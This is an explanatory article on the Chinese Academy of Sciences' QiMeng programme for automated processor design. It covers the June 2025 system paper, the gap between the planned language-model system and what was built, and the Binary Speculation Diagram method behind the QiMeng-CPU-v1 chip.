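# QiMeng, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' system for automated processor design

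## How processors are designed and what the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced

QiMeng is a research programme of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), China's national research organisation. It aims to design processors, and the basic software that runs on them, without human engineers. A processor is the chip, or the part of a chip, that carries out a program's instructions. By mid-2025 the programme had produced two processor designs and a collection of software tools, and its developers presented these together as the first fully automated system of its kind. The name is Chinese for "enlightenment", in the sense of a beginner's first lessons.

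### The announcement and its date

Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025) described the system in *QiMeng*, a paper posted on 5 June 2025 to arXiv, a server where researchers share papers before journal publication. The twenty authors come from the Institute of Computing Technology and the Institute of Software, both part of CAS, and from the University of CAS. The corresponding author, Yunji Chen, directs the State Key Laboratory of Processors at the Institute of Computing Technology. The planned system has a language model specialised in chip design at the bottom, two design programs above it and applications on top. When the paper was posted, the team had several applications working but had not yet joined the parts into one system.

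Five days later, on 10 June, the state-run Global Times reported on the system, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Develops World's First AI-Based Automated Processor Chip Design System*. TMTPOST's *World's First Fully AI-Designed Chip System "Qimeng" Officially Unveiled* (2025) presented the paper as the official launch of a system that handles the entire design process "with no manual intervention".

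Some of the news in the June paper was already public. RISC-V International's *Chinese Researchers Used AI to Design RISC-V CPU in Under 5 Hours* (2023) had relayed news of the first processor, QiMeng-CPU-v1, two years earlier. The group's own account, Institute of Computing Technology's *Breakthroughs in the State Key Laboratory of Processors* (2024), covers the same chip under its other name, Enlightenment-1. The second processor, QiMeng-CPU-v2, has its own conference paper from 2025. The June paper added a single plan that connects these results with the group's software tools.

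Some reports wrongly give January 2026 as QiMeng's release date. That is the issue date of *Fully automated processor chip design*, a short journal article by four members of the team (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The article went online on 29 November 2025, a press release followed on 23 December, and it then appeared in print in the January 2026 issue of *National Science Review* (volume 13, issue 1, pages 5 to 8). It is a Perspective, a format for opinion and overview. It proposes a "potential framework" for automated design, supports it with results the group had already published, and announces no new system. The arXiv record of the June paper still showed only its original version on 29 January 2026, and nothing else from the programme seems to have come out that month.

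The phrase "AI-based processor chip design system", used in several headlines, means a system that uses AI to design processors, not one for designing AI processors. AI processors, also called accelerators, are specialised chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit. QiMeng's two processors are general-purpose CPUs (central processing units), which can run any program, and the Institute of Computing Technology reports that the first runs the Linux operating system. Some of the programme's tools do write code for accelerators, specifically graphics processors.

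In a headline for *China claims to have developed the world's first AI-designed processor*, Tom's Hardware adds a different confusion by reporting that a large language model turned performance requests into a CPU. The team instead credits both processors to the Binary Speculation Diagram and an extension of it, in a later review article by Guan, Cheng and colleagues, *Data-Driven Automated Processor Design*. The diagram is a decision graph for a logic function in which a guessed 0 or 1 stands in for each branch that the method has not yet explored. QiMeng's language models do other jobs, such as writing hardware code and tuning software.

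### Gates and instruction sets

A digital processor consists of logic gates, small groups of transistors that take in one or more bits, each a 0 or a 1, and output another bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Gates wired together can add two numbers, compare them or choose between them. The circuit can also run a program step by step if it has storage cells, which hold bits from one tick of the chip's clock to the next. According to the Institute of Computing Technology, QiMeng-CPU-v1 has more than 4 million gates.

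An instruction set is the list of operations a processor can carry out and the bit pattern that represents each one. Software depends on this list and hardly at all on the underlying circuit, so processors with entirely different circuits can run the same program if they implement the same instruction set. Companies own most instruction sets in commercial use. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Advances Open-source Chip Ecosystem with RISC-V Breakthroughs* (2026), designers of high-end chips used to pay millions of dollars in licence fees, and RISC-V is an open alternative that anyone can use for free. Both QiMeng processors implement RISC-V.

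RISC-V also makes automated design easier because free programs can simulate a correct RISC-V processor. A designer can run the same code on the simulator and on the new circuit and compare the results. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor 2.0* that an earlier version of their AI design system checked its RISC-V processor this way, against a simulator named Spike.

### From specification to tape-out

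An ordinary processor project begins with a written specification that defines the instruction set and the targets for speed, power consumption and chip area. Architects then make the main structural choices, such as how many instructions the processor will work on at once.

Engineers next write the logic in a hardware description language (HDL) such as Verilog. HDL code resembles software, but it describes a circuit whose parts operate in parallel. It specifies which values the storage cells hold now and which they will hold after the next clock tick. This level of description is called register-transfer level (RTL).

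Verification, the search for errors in that code, happens alongside the design work. In simulation, a computer imitates the circuit on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a stated property holds in every case that the model covers. Engineers may also load the design into an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose logic they can reprogram. A processor on an FPGA runs real software far faster than a simulation does, but its speed is a poor guide to that of a manufactured version. When Krishna and colleagues had their system design the same encryption unit for both, it reached 1 GHz on an FPGA and 3.2 GHz in a layout for a 7-nanometre manufacturing process. The system produced substantially different circuits for the two.

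Writing the logic and verifying it make up most of front-end design. The back end starts with logic synthesis, which translates the HDL code into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. (Some engineers count synthesis as part of the front end.) Physical design gives each gate a position on the silicon and routes the wires. Software then checks that signals arrive in time and that the shapes in the layout obey the factory's thousands of rules. The finished layout is sent to the factory, a step called tape-out, and the factory uses it to make the masks that print the circuit onto silicon.

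Errors become expensive at this point because nobody can change the wiring in a finished chip. Krishna and colleagues, who work at a startup that automates chip design, estimate that the mask set for a 2-nanometre process costs over $30 million and a whole project over $400 million, with hundreds of people working for 18 to 36 months. These figures are for large commercial chips, and a small processor on an older process costs far less.

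Much of the work goes into verification because designers fear a failed tape-out. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people in the industry, found that verification takes about half of project time. Chen, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation*, cite industrial reports that it may take up to 80% of design effort. Even so, only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported first-silicon success in 2026, meaning that the first manufactured version needed no correction, down from 14.4% in 2024, according to Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, warns against inferring a cause from such year-to-year changes, because the mix of projects also changes.

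Much of this flow was automated long before QiMeng. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns a hardware description into a checked, manufacturable layout. According to *Fabless Quantum Chip Design and Commercial Production* (2026), mature EDA tools handle synthesis, placement, routing, timing analysis, power optimisation and the final checks. In the system paper, Zhang and colleagues write that the tools cannot fully automate logic design, instruction set extensions or software adaptation. The table shows roughly how the work was divided between engineers and tools when they wrote.

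| Step | What comes out of it | Who did the work in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and architecture | A written description and a plan of the main parts | People |
| Logic design | HDL code | Mostly people |
| Verification | Evidence that the code does what the specification asks | Tools run the simulations and proofs; people write the tests and properties, and repair the errors |
| Logic synthesis | A netlist of gates | Tools |
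| Physical design and final checks | A layout ready for the factory | Tools, with engineers setting targets and resolving failures |
| Basic software | A compiler, an operating system and fast libraries for the new chip | Mostly people |

There is also a shortage of skilled labour for the manual steps. Chen and colleagues compare 78,100 hardware designers with 1,795,300 software developers. They add that generating designs faster will not relieve the shortage by itself, because every AI-generated design also needs to be verified.

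The right-hand column has quickly become outdated. In May 2026, Krishna and colleagues described a system of AI agents that took an accelerator from a short written request to a layout on an FPGA in about 80 hours. By November, *ChipOmni* (2026) had described an agent that turned a plain-language specification into a complete layout for a small chip. The chip, a RISC-V processor with memory and peripherals, has 224,181 logic cells on 5.42 square millimetres. QiMeng's claim to be first therefore has to be judged against what existed in June 2025, or in 2023 for the first processor.

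### Church's problem

The group traces its work to a 1957 question from the American logician Alonzo Church, who asked whether a procedure can derive a circuit from a precise statement of how its outputs must relate to its inputs. *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (Drucker and Rabinovich, 2025) quotes Church's description of the task, which is to "find recursion equivalences representing a circuit that satisfies the given requirement", or else to determine that no such circuit exists.

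In modern notation, the requirement is a relation S(I, O) between a stream of inputs I and a stream of outputs O. The task is to find a program P for which S(I, P(I)) holds for every possible I. The program must be causal: its output at any moment may depend only on the inputs up to that moment. Some requirements therefore have no solution, such as putting out a 1 one tick before each request arrives.

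J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved a central version of this problem in 1969, although Zhang and colleagues write in the system paper that it remains unsolved. The 1969 solution covers requirements written in a particular formal logic (monadic second-order logic) and circuits with a finite number of internal states. As Drucker and Rabinovich explain it, the method turns the formula into an automaton, an abstract machine that accepts exactly the permitted pairs of input and output streams. It then turns the automaton into a game in which one player chooses the inputs and the other chooses the outputs. An algorithm determines which player can always win. If the output player can, the winning strategy is a finite machine that serves as the circuit. Otherwise, no circuit can meet the requirement.

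Church's original wording also covered systems with infinitely many states, for which no complete solution exists. But a real processor has a finite number of storage cells, so in principle it belongs to the finite case, which has been solved.

The 1969 method is hard to use in practice. It needs the full requirement as a logical formula, but people who commission processors write in ordinary language, with gaps and ambiguities. There are also too many possible designs to check one by one. A circuit with n input bits and one output bit has 2ⁿ possible input patterns, and each pattern can map to 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible functions, or 256 for n = 3. Zhang and colleagues put the number of possible designs for a 32-bit CPU at 10^(10^540), which 2^(2ⁿ) reaches at about n = 1,800. The automaton in Büchi and Landweber's first step can also grow vastly larger than the logical formula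 it came from.

The CAS Institute of Computing Technology describes its processor design task as learning a logic function from examples of inputs with their correct outputs, which are available in bulk from old test suites or from programs that generate tests. This avoids the need for a logical formula. However, Church asked for a circuit whose derivation guarantees that it is right on every input, and a finite set of examples leaves almost all inputs unseen. Whether the circuit deserves trust therefore depends on how the method determines the outputs for the unseen inputs and on how anyone checks the result. The examples also depend on human work, since somebody had to define the correct behaviour they record.

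### The two claims and the evidence for them

The programme's publications and the press coverage repeatedly claim that the design process is fully automated and that the results are comparable to the work of human experts, but both claims are vaguer than they sound.

"Fully automated" could cover the whole path from a plain-language request to a layout, or only part of it. The Institute of Computing Technology calls Enlightenment-1 the first fully automated processor chip "designed without human intervention". The project's website, the Intelligent Processor Research Center's *QiMeng*, describes the aim of the CPU work more exactly as automating "the front-end of an entire CPU starting from I/Os", that is, from examples of inputs and outputs. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Unveils World's First Fully Automated AI Chip Design System* (2025) likewise applies the much-repeated figure of five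 hours to the front end. Zhang and colleagues write in the Perspective that existing EDA tools can take over steps such as floorplanning and placement. Using those tools is consistent with the claim of full automation because they are automatic too, but it would count against the claim if engineers had to prepare the examples, divide up the problem or guide the tools.

A manufactured chip can show that the circuit works, but not how many people helped design it, so the evidence for full automation has to come from the papers. The relevant details are what the method received as input, which steps it performed, and what the team did by hand before and after. For the complete system, the evidence is the June 2025 design paper, which can establish what the team intends and which parts it reports as finished.

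The meaning of "comparable to human experts" depends on the benchmark. TechNode relayed the claim as a match with human experts "across multiple key metrics". The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, lists the comparisons that favour the programme: the first processor with the Intel 486, the second with the ARM Cortex-A53, and the generated software with OpenBLAS and cuBLAS, two widely used libraries of fast mathematical routines. The 486 went on sale in 1989 and the Cortex-A53 dates from the 2010s, so matching either shows that the method has reached what experts could do at that time. The libraries are a harder test because engineers still maintain and tune them. Speed is also only one concern in processor design, along with power consumption and area.

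The evidence here is more varied. QiMeng-CPU-v1 is a manufactured chip, and its comparison with the 486 relies on Dhrystone, a small, old benchmark of integer speed. QiMeng-CPU-v2 ran on an FPGA. Under Wang's scheme for assessing hardware evidence, a test on a chip or an FPGA board shows how that hardware behaved in that configuration. It does not show that the design is right for every program, and a result on an FPGA does not establish how a manufactured chip would behave. The software tools have been timed against existing libraries, which compares them directly with expert work on the tasks and machines the team chose.

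Benchmarks for models that write hardware code usually measure the share of test problems a model solves at the first attempt. The scores are mostly used to rank models against each other. Zhang and colleagues report in the Perspective that their 7-billion-parameter CodeV-R1 equals or beats DeepSeek-R1, a general model with 671 billion parameters. That result is about efficient training, and the comparison did not include human engineers.

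## What the QiMeng system paper describes and how much of it had been built

In June 2025, the complete QiMeng system had been proposed but not built. This is easy to miss because Zhang and colleagues describe both finished and planned parts in the present tense. For example, they write that they "construct" the language model at the bottom of the system, although their roadmap puts its training in the future.

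### Three layers that depend on each other

The language model at the bottom of the plan is the Large Processor Chip Model (LPCM). The two design programs above it are the Hardware Design Agent and the Software Design Agent. An agent here is a program in which a language model plans a task, runs outside tools such as simulators, and uses their results to choose the next step. Typical applications are designing a processor and tuning an operating system for it.

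No layer is easy to build first. Training the LPCM takes a great deal of chip design data, and little exists. The agents need the LPCM's knowledge, and the applications need both. Zhang and colleagues therefore plan to build the system from the top down, although they designed it from the bottom up. They start with applications that run on a general-purpose language model. This lets them learn how to connect a model to design tools and collect data for training the LPCM later.

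### Four obstacles and the proposed answers

Zhang and colleagues give four reasons why a general-purpose language model cannot simply design a processor, and they planned the LPCM around them.

One problem is that much chip knowledge takes the form of graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. A data flow graph, for instance, shows which operations pass their results to which others. A language model works on a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), so someone must first flatten the graph into a list. Neighbouring points in the graph can then end up far apart in the list, and the model fails to capture the connection between them.

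The planned LPCM would instead process graphs with a graph neural network. Such a network assigns a list of numbers to each point and repeatedly updates it using the lists of neighbouring points, so that each list comes to reflect the point's surroundings. Together, the lists yield an embedding, a numerical summary of the graph. The language model represents words in a different numerical scheme, so contrastive learning is used to align the two. It trains on graphs paired with descriptions, moving each graph's embedding closer to that of its own description and away from those of the others. The language model would then receive the aligned embedding alongside the text.

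The LPCM should also be able to produce graphs, such as circuit diagrams and layouts. Zhang and colleagues list several ways to do this without choosing one. The model could write the graph out as text, or produce an embedding that a second model turns back into a graph. It could also use a decision diagram such as the Binary Speculation Diagram (BSD), the representation used for both QiMeng processors.

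The next obstacle is a shortage of suitable training data. Public code collections contain 1.91 million samples of Verilog, compared with 80.6 million of Python. The LPCM is supposed to learn how a decision at one design stage affects the others, but most of this material covers only a single stage. A Verilog file, for example, usually comes without the layout that engineers made from it.

The team proposes generating the missing examples. It would train a separate model for each of six stages (fast libraries, the operating system kernel, the compiler, logic design, circuit design and physical design), then chain the models so that each one's output becomes the next one's input. Each run through the chain would produce one design at every stage, and the LPCM would train on these runs as worked examples, starting with short, simple ones. It would then train by reinforcement learning, with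 rewards based on automated tests.

Errors accumulate in a chain like this. If each of the six models were right 90% of the time, only about 53% of the runs would be right at every step. Zhang and colleagues describe tests for the reinforcement learning, but no filter to keep faulty runs out of the earlier training. They also don't report the LPCM's size, the amount of training data or any test scores.

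Correctness is an obstacle because a language model picks its output by probability, while a processor has to be right practically always. In the Perspective, Zhang and colleagues put the correctness that Intel's Pentium 4 required at 99.99999999999%, or one error in ten trillion cases. They cite an article on AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, so the figure's origin is unclear. Whatever Intel's real target was, a processor needs a very low error rate because, at a billion instructions per second, it executes ten trillion in less than three hours.

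The LPCM would handle this with an inner loop of verification and repair. At certain steps in its reasoning, the model calls a tool that checks the intermediate design. If the check fails, the model goes back to the last step that passed, adds the error report to its input and generates the failed step again.

The last obstacle is the vast number of possible designs. Engineers narrow them down in stages, each of which fixes more details and rules out most of the remaining designs. But an early choice may exclude the best layout before anyone has seen a layout. QiMeng would search across the stages with an outer loop that divides the design into parts, predicts or measures the performance of each version, and abandons the poor ones.

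Dividing a design into parts, where possible, greatly reduces the number of candidates to search. There are 2^(2^32) functions with 32 input bits and one output bit, and the exponent alone is about 4.3 billion. If the wanted function splits into two parts with 16 inputs each, there are 2^65,536 candidates for each part, or 2^65,537 in total if the parts can be tested separately. This is still far too many to list, so the search needs good guesses about where to look, which the LPCM is meant to supply.

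### The Hardware Design Agent, followed through one module

The Hardware Design Agent combines the two loops. Zhang and colleagues describe its steps in general terms, which are easier to follow with an example. Suppose someone has asked for a RISC-V processor. One of its modules is the shifter, which moves the bits of a 32-bit number left or right.

1. The agent begins with the undivided processor as the root of a search tree. The LPCM proposes ways to divide it, and each becomes a branch. One branch might have separate circuits for left and right shifts. Another might use a single right-shift circuit and, for left shifts, reverse the order of the bits before and after. The second version takes up less area, but signals have further to travel. The agent drops the branches that look unpromising.
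2. The LPCM extracts the part of the specification that concerns the shifter and writes HDL code for it.
3. The agent converts the code into a BSD and simulates it on a sample of inputs with known correct outputs. Suppose the code contains a common Verilog mistake: when it shifts a negative number to the right, it fills the gap with zeros where it should copy the sign bit. The simulation shows wrong outputs.
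4. The agent finds the faulty nodes in the diagram and splits them according to one more input bit, an operation called Shannon expansion. In symbols, f = x·f₁ + x̄·f₀, where f₁ is the function when bit x is 1 and f₀ the function when it is 0. A split on the sign bit separates negative numbers from the rest, so the agent can correct one case and leave the other alone. It then tests again.
5. Once the modules have passed their tests, the agent puts them together and measures the speed, power consumption and area of the whole design.
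6. If the single right-shift circuit turns out to slow the processor down, the agent returns to the point where the branches divided and tries the version with two circuits. It stores the result to guide later decisions.

The test in step 3 can only be partial, because a shifter with 32 data bits, 5 bits for the distance and 2 for the type of shift has 2^39 possible inputs, about 550 billion. The mistake with the sign bit affects roughly one input in eight, so even a tiny sample would expose it. But if only a single input gave a wrong output, a random sample of a million would have about a 1 in 550,000 chance of including it. Zhang and colleagues write that the diagram "asymptotically approaches 100% correctness". That describes what happens as testing continues, but leaves open how many errors remain when testing stops.

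The agent also needs to know the correct outputs. For a standard shifter, an existing RISC-V simulator can supply them. Zhang and colleagues do not explain where the correct outputs would come from if a customer asked in plain language for something new, which the LPCM is meant to make possible.

### The Software Design Agent

A new processor is of little use without software, and RISC-V makes software harder to provide because chip designers can combine its nearly 100 optional extensions as they like. The operating system openEuler alone has more than 10,000 code repositories with 4 million files, and Zhang and colleagues argue that people cannot check all of it by hand for every combination of extensions.

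The Software Design Agent uses the same pair of loops. For example, it might start with a matrix multiplication routine that already works on another chip. In the inner loop, the language model writes several rough versions for the new processor. The agent tests the better ones and compares records of their execution to find the smallest faulty piece of code, perhaps a loop that stops one row too early. A solver called Z3, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, then constructs a replacement that matches the behaviour of the original. The agent gives Z3 only a fragment because such solvers struggle with large programs.

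The outer loop makes the working routine faster. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences of choices and spends more effort on those that have scored well so far. One choice might be to cut the matrices into blocks that fit into the chip's fastest memory. The language model helps discard poor options, and the agent times the others.

This agent's task is easier than the hardware agent's in one respect, because the original program provides the correct output for any input. The hardware agent has such a reference only if someone has already built or simulated the same design.

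### What existed in June 2025

The roadmap has three phases. In the first, the team builds applications with a general-purpose model in place of the LPCM, combines the resulting components into the two agents, generates training data and trains the LPCM. In the second, it rebuilds the agents and applications on the trained LPCM. In the third, it keeps alternating between these two processes.

Zhang and colleagues write that the work "is still in the first phase". Six kinds of application were running: designing processor front ends, generating HDL, tuning operating systems, constructing compilers, translating programs between AI chips, and generating fast libraries. They report in the abstract that "several components" are complete. The rest of the first phase, including assembling the agents and training the LPCM, had yet to be done.

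Zhang and colleagues write that both processors, QiMeng-CPU-v1 and QiMeng-CPU-v2, "currently operate without utilizing LPCM". The plan is for the LPCM to write the first version of a design, but QiMeng-CPU-v1 began as a random diagram, which the verification and repair loop gradually corrected. For QiMeng-CPU-v2, the team added the loop that divides the design into parts, but used a conventional search algorithm to find the divisions, which the LPCM is supposed to propose.

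| Part of the plan | Intended form | State in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| LPCM | One model for text and graphs, trained on designs that run through every stage | Not trained; general-purpose models and models fine-tuned on code took its place |
| Hardware agent, inner loop | The LPCM writes HDL code, and the BSD method checks and repairs it | The BSD method worked for both processors, without a language model |
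| Hardware agent, outer loop | The LPCM proposes divisions, and measurements select among them | Conventional search found the divisions for QiMeng-CPU-v2 |
| Software agent | Both loops in one agent that handles text and graphs | Separate tools used parts of the loops and worked mainly on text |
| Complete system | All three layers working together | Future work |

The name LPCM adds to the confusion because Zhang and colleagues also use it for the stand-in. They write that their CodeV models, which generate HDL code, use the LPCM. But these are general-purpose models that the team fine-tuned on hardware code, and they have none of the planned components for handling graphs.

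*Large Processor Chip Model* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from the same institute, gives a second way to classify the work, using three levels of automation. At Level 1, people design the system and the model helps with code snippets and parameters, for which an ordinary chatbot such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek may be enough. At Level 2, the model completes some subtasks alone, but experts step in for the hardest ones, such as designing the rules that keep memory consistent between several processor cores. At Level 3, a person makes a request such as "a power-efficient RISC-V processor" and the model does everything else.

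The worked example in that paper, a hardware and software design for a method of rendering three-dimensional scenes, is at Level 1. Chang and colleagues rate their own compiler project at Level 2 and call Level 3 compilers "largely theoretical". The QiMeng system paper sets out a method for Level 3 automation, which the institute had not demonstrated for a whole system.

The team's phrase "fully automated system" thus described a goal, but the press reported it as something that already worked. TechNode wrote that the system "enables end-to-end automation" from hardware to basic software and credited it with the first processor. That processor was sent for manufacture in 2021, about four years before the system paper, and was designed without an LPCM. Claims of automation can still be true of the separate tools, each of which handles one part of the work. In June 2025, people still had to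 choose a tool for each task and connect its results to the next.

### The narrower plan in the Perspective

Zhang and colleagues are more cautious in their journal article of November 2025. They describe what a fully automated system "should" contain and reduce the plan to three components: a specialised language model that turns a specification into a first design, a mechanism that repairs errors, and a search guided by measured performance. They no longer present the gap between text and graphs as an obstacle. They still describe a shortage of data, but propose a different remedy. Language models would summarise existing hardware code in plain language and check the summaries, producing pairs of descriptions and code without a chain of six models.

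The biggest change concerns the role of existing EDA software. In the system paper, Zhang and colleagues want the Hardware Design Agent to bypass the usual sequence of logic, circuit and physical design, and they mention a later move beyond Boolean logic and today's standard transistor technology. Chang and colleagues also expect Level 3 to replace traditional design tools, although in their description the model runs several of them. The Perspective drops this ambition. Its new framework "does not conflict with" the established flow, and existing tools can do the logic optimisation, placement, performance evaluation and verification, using scripts written by the language model.

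This version, in which a model directs ordinary tools, is much easier to build because those tools already produce layouts that factories accept. But it gives up some of the promised benefit because it keeps most of the old boundaries between stages. The system paper's case for beating human designers depends on searching across all the stages at once.

The evidence in the Perspective comes from separate projects. It uses a CodeV model as the example for reading specifications, QiMeng-CPU-v1 for repairing errors, and two software tools for searching for better performance. None of these examples combines all three components. The Perspective also promises "100% functional correctness" through repair, but the processor it gives as an example has an accuracy of over 99.99999999999%.

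### Signs of progress since then

No publication from 2026 seems to report a trained LPCM or a finished version of either agent. In late 2025, Zhang and colleagues still listed the processors, the HDL models and the software tools as separate applications on the project's website. In the overview there, they credit "large language models (LLMs), agents, and Boolean logic generation technologies" and do not mention the LPCM.

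*QiMeng-ChipV-RTL* (Lyu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), again with Yunji Chen as corresponding author, describes the closest system to the planned hardware agent. Its team of cooperating agents turns long specifications into Verilog. A planner writes a code skeleton with gaps, a retriever finds the passages of the specification that each gap requires, and several coding agents fill the gaps. A merger joins the pieces. Then a debugger simulates the result, traces any wrong signal back through the code, consults the relevant passages again and edits individual lines.

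The approach relies on each piece of hardware code depending on only a small part of the specification, an assumption Lyu and colleagues call information locality. They test it by estimating how strongly each paragraph of a specification predicts each piece of code. From these estimates they calculate an entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, and divide it by its maximum, log₂ N, where N is the number of paragraphs. A value of 0 means a single paragraph holds all the relevant information, and 1 means the information is spread evenly across all of them. Hardware designs averaged 0.73, compared with 0.82 for a software task. The gap is modest and the comparison includes only one piece of software, but the result gives some support to the idea that a model can write a module from its own section of the specification.

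This is recognisably the decompose, generate, test and repair sequence of the 2025 plan, but it differs in several ways. It uses Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3, general-purpose language models developed outside the institute. The planner divides the code to keep each writing task short, whereas the planned outer loop would divide it to improve performance. A language model edits the code to repair it, without using BSD. Lyu and colleagues measured area, delay and power at the end and did not use them to guide the design.

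With Claude, the system produced working code for 45.0% of the 60 modules in RealBench, a benchmark that the group built from real open-source designs, compared with 19.6% for Claude alone. The debugger used the same tests that determined the score, so the 45.0% applies to cases where a complete set of tests already exists. In ordinary projects, somebody has to write those tests. Of the 40 modules that came from a small CPU core, 47.5% passed. A processor needs all of its modules, so this route was still well short of producing whole processors, which the BSD method had done without a language model.

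The same experiments raise a doubt about the LPCM. CodeV-R1, the group's specialised model, solved 7.1% of RealBench on its own, far less than Claude. CodeV-R1 is small, and a full LPCM might do much better. But the plan depends on specialised training beating general ability, which it had not yet done on these long, realistic tasks.

### The planned self-improvement loop

In the third phase of the roadmap, QiMeng is supposed to improve itself. Better applications would produce better design data for training the LPCM, and the improved LPCM would then make the applications better. Zhang and colleagues took the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in theory how a machine could build copies of itself. They present self-improvement as a hope and don't estimate how fast the system would improve or where it would stop.

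The tests limit how good the loop's designs can get, because each model trains on the previous model's designs, including any errors the tests missed. If a shifter fails on just one of 550 billion inputs, it will probably pass the tests and be used as a correct example to train the next model. More rounds do not remove such errors unless the tests also improve.

Chen has since described a larger loop, in which AI would design better AI chips and those chips would make better AI possible. In a talk at the World Laureates Forum, he said this might form a new cycle of recursive self-improvement, according to 张 (2026), *当AI开始“造芯”，人类最需要哪种能力？*, a report published on 1 November 2026 by the business news outlet Yicai. 深视新闻's *AI自己造“大脑”会怎样？* (2026), a local television report, covered a similar remark he had made at a forum in Shenzhen on 19 September, that AI may begin to iterate on itself once it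 can design its own chips.

The roadmap's loop runs entirely in software, using design tools, simulators and computing time, so it could go through many rounds without anyone making a chip. Chen's version includes a factory, so each round would have to wait for manufacturing. It also calls for accelerators, whereas QiMeng's processors are general-purpose CPUs. Chen's example in November 2026 was QiMeng-CPU-v2 from the year before, which he compared with a mainstream processor of more than ten years ago. According to 张, Chen expects automatically designed processors to equal or surpass human designs "sooner or later".

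## The first processor, from mathematical method to manufactured chip

QiMeng-CPU-v1 is the programme's oldest result. The team sent the design to a manufacturer in December 2021, and the manufactured chip runs Linux. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (Cheng, Jin and colleagues, arXiv, June 2023) describes the method and the chip. *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* (Cheng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is a shorter, peer-reviewed account presented at IJCAI, a major AI conference. The method uses no language model. It learns, by guessing, testing and refining, a function that maps input bits to output bits, and the finished function is the circuit.

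### A processor as one large function

On each tick of its clock, a simple processor computes its next state from its current state and an instruction. The state is the contents of its storage cells: the registers that hold a program's data, some control registers, and the program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction. Once a designer has chosen the storage cells, the rest of the design is a fixed function that takes the instruction and the current state as input bits and outputs the bits of the next state.

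For QiMeng-CPU-v1, this function has 1,798 input bits and 1,826 output bits. A complete table of it would have 2^1798 rows and 1,826 output columns, so there are 2^(1826 × 2^1798) possible tables. Cheng and colleagues round this to 10^(10^540), and the system paper later repeated that figure, but the formula gives a number nearer to 10^(10^544). They compare it with about 10^2500 for the chip floorplans that other AI methods have produced, and conclude that no machine had designed anything from so large a space.

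The number is a poor measure of difficulty because it depends only on how many bits go in and out. Even a useless circuit that has the same inputs and outputs but always gives 0 is one choice from the same space. Nearly all the tables in that space are also patternless, and no circuit that fits in the universe could compute them. A fairer count would include only circuits of the size the method produced. There are at most about 10^(60 million) circuits with about 4.3 million gates, where each gate takes its two inputs from anywhere in the circuit. That is still far too many to search one by one, so the method has to exploit regularities in the function.

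### Guessing, splitting and sampling

The Binary Speculation Diagram (BSD) is a variant of the binary decision diagram, a standard way to represent a logic function. Each node of a decision diagram stands for one input bit and has two branches, one for 0 and one for 1. Following the branches that match an input leads to a leaf with the correct output. In a BSD, the outputs at some leaves are still guesses.

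The method begins with no nodes at all, just a guessed constant for each output bit. It then picks an input bit x and splits the function F in two by Shannon expansion:

F = x̄·F(x=0) + x·F(x=1)

The bar means NOT, the dot means AND, and the plus sign means OR. F(x=0) is the function with x fixed at 0. In hardware, the formula describes a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of two signals.

After a split, the method makes a new guess for each of the two leaves. It fixes the bits it has already split on at their values for that leaf, varies the others, and collects the correct outputs for a sample of inputs. If the outputs are all 0 or all 1, the leaf becomes that constant and is not split again. If they differ, the method guesses the more common value and may split the leaf again later.

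The majority function outputs 1 when at least two of its three inputs, a, b and c, are 1, and it is small enough to work through by hand. Four of the eight possible input combinations give 1, so a guess of 0 is right half the time.

| Bits split so far | Guesses at the leaves | Inputs answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 for everything | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| a | 0 if a is 0; 1 if a is 1 | 6 of 8 (75%) |
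| a and b | 0 if both are 0; 1 if both are 1; an arbitrary guess if they differ | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| a, b and c | The exact output everywhere | 8 of 8 (100%) |

The second split does not improve accuracy, but it determines the output when a and b agree and reduces the problem to copying c when they differ.

The real method splits on the bit that it estimates, from samples, will increase accuracy the most. Plateaus like the one in the table can leave it with no basis for choosing. An extreme case is the parity function, which outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. Accuracy stays at 50% until the method has split on every bit, so no choice looks better than any other.

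### Merging nodes that do the same job

Each round of splitting can double the number of leaves, so splitting alone would soon produce more than any computer could handle. Forty rounds could produce a trillion leaves, and the processor has 1,798 input bits. The method therefore looks for leaves that represent the same remaining function and merges them. In the majority example, the leaves for a = 0, b = 1 and for a = 1, b = 0 both equal c, so a single node can replace them.

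Cheng and colleagues demonstrate this on a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. Its top output bit, c₈, is itself a majority function of three bits. These are the leading bits of the two numbers, a₇ and b₇, and the carry from the seven lower positions, and c₈ is 1 when at least two of them are 1. The next output bit, c₇, depends on the same three bits. Splitting on a₇ and b₇ gives the two outputs eight leaves in total. Two are constants, and each of the other six equals either the carry or its opposite, so only those two functions are left to build.

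Such matches are easier to find if related outputs split on the same bits in the same order. To decide which outputs belong together, the method uses a quantity called Boolean distance:

Dist(f, g) = C(f) + C(g) − C(f, g)

C(f) is the size of a circuit for f alone, and C(f, g) is the size of one that computes both functions. The distance is the number of nodes the two functions can share. The name is confusing because a larger distance means the functions have more in common. The distance between c₈ and c₇ is 23 + 43 − 46 = 20, compared with 11 for c₈ and c₄. The true sizes are unknown while the method is still learning the function, so it estimates them by growing small, rough diagrams.

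The finished adder has 139 nodes. Without merging, and with the bits in random order, it would have about 65,536. For the whole processor, the method produced about a million nodes.

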